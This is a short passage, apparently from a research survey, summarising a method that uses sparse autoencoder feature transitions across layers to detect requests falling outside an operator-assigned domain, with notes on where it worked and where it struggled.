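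*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* avoids the question of what a closed model has seen by defining a request as OOD if it falls outside the job that an operator has given the model, such as a banking question put to a travel assistant. The operator can describe that job and collect examples of it, so nobody needs access to the training data. The method records which entries of a sparse autoencoder are active in each layer of the network and learns which ones usually follow one another for requests within the job. It worked fairly well when the permitted topics were broad, but the smaller of two models did much worse on a dataset with 150 narrowly defined kinds of request. Success at this task shows that a system can keep to its assigned topics, but a request outside those topics may still resemble many examples in the model's training data.
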